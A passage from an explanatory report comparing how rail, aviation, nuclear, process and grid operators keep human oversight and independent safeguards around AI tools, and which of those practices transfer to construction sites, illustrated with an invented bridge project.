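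Automatic disconnection is an independent protection, but it protects the line more than the grid, because the power moves to other lines, which may then overload. Operators therefore plan for the loss of any single line or generator, so that one failure should not black out a region. Mussi and colleagues describe a hypothetical operator who trusts the AI in an emergency, neglects a manual action and lets the failures spread.

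The researchers want the software to tell operators clearly when it is unsure or failing, and they want operators to be able to return to manual control. They assessed their proposed uses against a European checklist for trustworthy AI and concluded that such systems need stress testing and continuous monitoring. This self-assessment of systems still at the planning stage is much weaker evidence than a regulator's approval.

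### The case for human override, and its limits

People often know things the software does not, such as what a crew has just told them by phone. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI is weakest in a crisis, when events differ most from its training data, and that people are better at making sense of a new situation and improvising. If people could not override the software, nobody could correct a fault its designers had not foreseen.

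Yet the officers of the Royal Majesty could override the autopilot at any time and didn't, because nothing on the bridge convinced them to. An override only helps if someone notices the error, decides what to do and acts in time. Sharma and Pursiainen also accept that stress and too much information make human judgement worse in the same crises in which the AI fails. For some jobs, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, people are too slow.

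Overriding an automated system can itself be a mistake. In 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen, Germany, and their collision-avoidance equipment issued instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. A controller who had noticed the danger late told the first crew to descend. They followed the controller, the other crew followed their equipment, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the equipment when its instructions conflict with the controller's.

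The controller at Überlingen was alone, busy with another aircraft and working with some equipment switched off for maintenance. Defenders of override can argue that better conditions might have prevented the crash, and they are probably right, but time pressure often comes with bad conditions. Mussi and colleagues want final decisions to stay under human supervision, but they concede that how far this is feasible remains an open question.

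Much of the disagreement about overrides disappears if operators can add caution quickly but face restrictions on removing it. A nuclear operator may always start a shutdown but may not cancel a correct one, and a railway controller may always stop trains but needs confirmation before restarting them. This approach depends on having a safe state to return to. A stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and cutting off a city's electricity endangers people in hospitals and lifts.

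Sharma and Pursiainen propose combining four kinds of oversight. Software acts alone within fixed limits where people are too slow. Elsewhere, a person supervises and can step in, approves each action, or sets the goals and limits in advance. They recommend approval for high-consequence decisions such as restoring a service. If the person does nothing, a supervised action still goes ahead, while one that needs approval does not. The proposal is based on reasoning, not trial results. Approval also fails if people accept wrong advice, as several pilots did in the airport experiment.

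### The sectors compared

| Sector | What AI may do | Independent protection | What the operator must be able to do | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Find faults, advise on dispatching, perhaps reschedule trains itself | Interlocking for trains, but mostly procedures for track workers | Stop trains at once, and confirm that the track is clear | Risk assessment under the Common Safety Method, with updated guidance due |
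| Aviation | Assist, act under oversight, and later operate with little intervention | Separate warnings about the ground and other aircraft | Understand alerts, override the system and recover | Intended use, data, performance and monitoring, under rules still in draft |
| Nuclear | Uses that depend on autonomy and the consequences of failure | Automatic safety systems that need no early human action | Start a safety system, but not cancel a correct one | A safety case |
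| Process plants | Advise on or adjust normal operation | A separate safety system with its own sensor, logic and valve | Shut down the plant, and test the safety system | A safety report for the most hazardous sites |
| Electricity grids | Recommend ways to relieve overloads | Automatic disconnection, and spare capacity for one failure | Check advice before the last time to decide, and return to manual control | Stress tests and monitoring, as proposed by researchers |

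Every case in the table has at least one safeguard besides the operator's approval to prevent a wrong output from causing a death. Track work may be an exception, because Hines finds that protection for track workers sometimes fails.

### What transfers to construction

Control rooms have fairly stable teams, fixed equipment and simulators in which staff can practise rare failures. On a building site, the crew and layout may change within a week, and there may be no simulator for most tasks. Before copying a practice, a contractor can ask whether it would still work under each of these site conditions.

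| Practice | With a crew that arrived today | After the layout changes | Without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection that does not use the AI | Yes | Only if somebody checks it again | Yes |
| Anyone can stop the job, but software cannot restart it | Yes, after a short briefing | Yes | Yes |
| Checking every safety-related output against a separate source | Only if the checker knows the source | Yes, if the source is up to date | Yes |
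| Relying on the tool's record elsewhere | Partly | No, unless the new layout is similar | Partly |
| Knowing from experience when the tool goes wrong | No | Partly | No |
| Regular practice with failures | No | No | No |

The first two practices are cheap and transfer well to infrastructure projects. A barrier protects even a delivery driver who has never heard of the camera system. But crews move barriers much more often than refineries move valves, so somebody has to inspect them every shift, or the site will end up relying on a safeguard that doesn't work, as happened with the switch at Buncefield.

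EASA's choice between proving that a tool is reliable and checking its outputs is also useful to contractors, although most can only check outputs because they rarely have the data to prove that an LLM or a camera is reliable on their own site. For documents, the contractor therefore has to check every output that affects safety. Nobody can check whether a camera has missed a hazard each time its alarm stays silent, but the contractor can still copy the idea of declaring where a system works. On the invented bridge, the contractor writes that the camera alarm counts as an extra layer of protection only under the site lights, on the one-way lorry route and with no stacks higher than two metres. When the site no longer meets these conditions, the supervisor treats the alarm as switched off.

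Simulator training is the hardest of these practices to transfer to infrastructure projects, and short drills are a poor but affordable substitute. At the start of a shift, with the vehicles parked, the supervisor on the invented site announces that camera three has failed, and the crew show where they would walk and who would direct the lorries. The drill takes ten minutes and includes anyone who joined that day. It can't reproduce the pressure of a real delivery at 2 a.m., and nobody has measured how much such drills help people who work with AI. For rare emergencies, the contractor should assume that the crew have had no practice and design the site so that they don't need any.

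Construction also has no regulatory approval step for most AI tools before they are used. Technical approval covers the design of a highway bridge but not the cameras in the site compound. HSE has tried one sandbox on the barriers to using new safety technology in construction, and another in which regulators, construction companies and developers explore how regulation could improve health and safety. Neither provides a certificate that a contractor could request from a supplier, so the contractor has to ask the supplier EASA's questions directly.

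A site crew can use the "last time to decide" wherever it can plan the sequence of work in advance. Suppose the next train on the invented line is due at 5:10 a.m., the railway needs 35 minutes to inspect and reopen the line, and lowering a beam to a safe position takes 15. The crew leader has to decide by 4:20 whether to abandon the lift, and writes that time on the plan before the shift. If the software's prediction is the only evidence at 4:20 that the lift will finish on time, the crew lowers the beam to the safe position.

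Finally, the safety engineer asks which of the site's checks take their figures from the same source as the AI. The same question might have kept the Royal Majesty from running aground. The LLM's lifting plan, the crane's display and the supervisor's checklist all give the distance from the crane to the beam as 14 metres, but all three figures come from one survey file. The engineer measures the distance with a tape and gets 16 metres.
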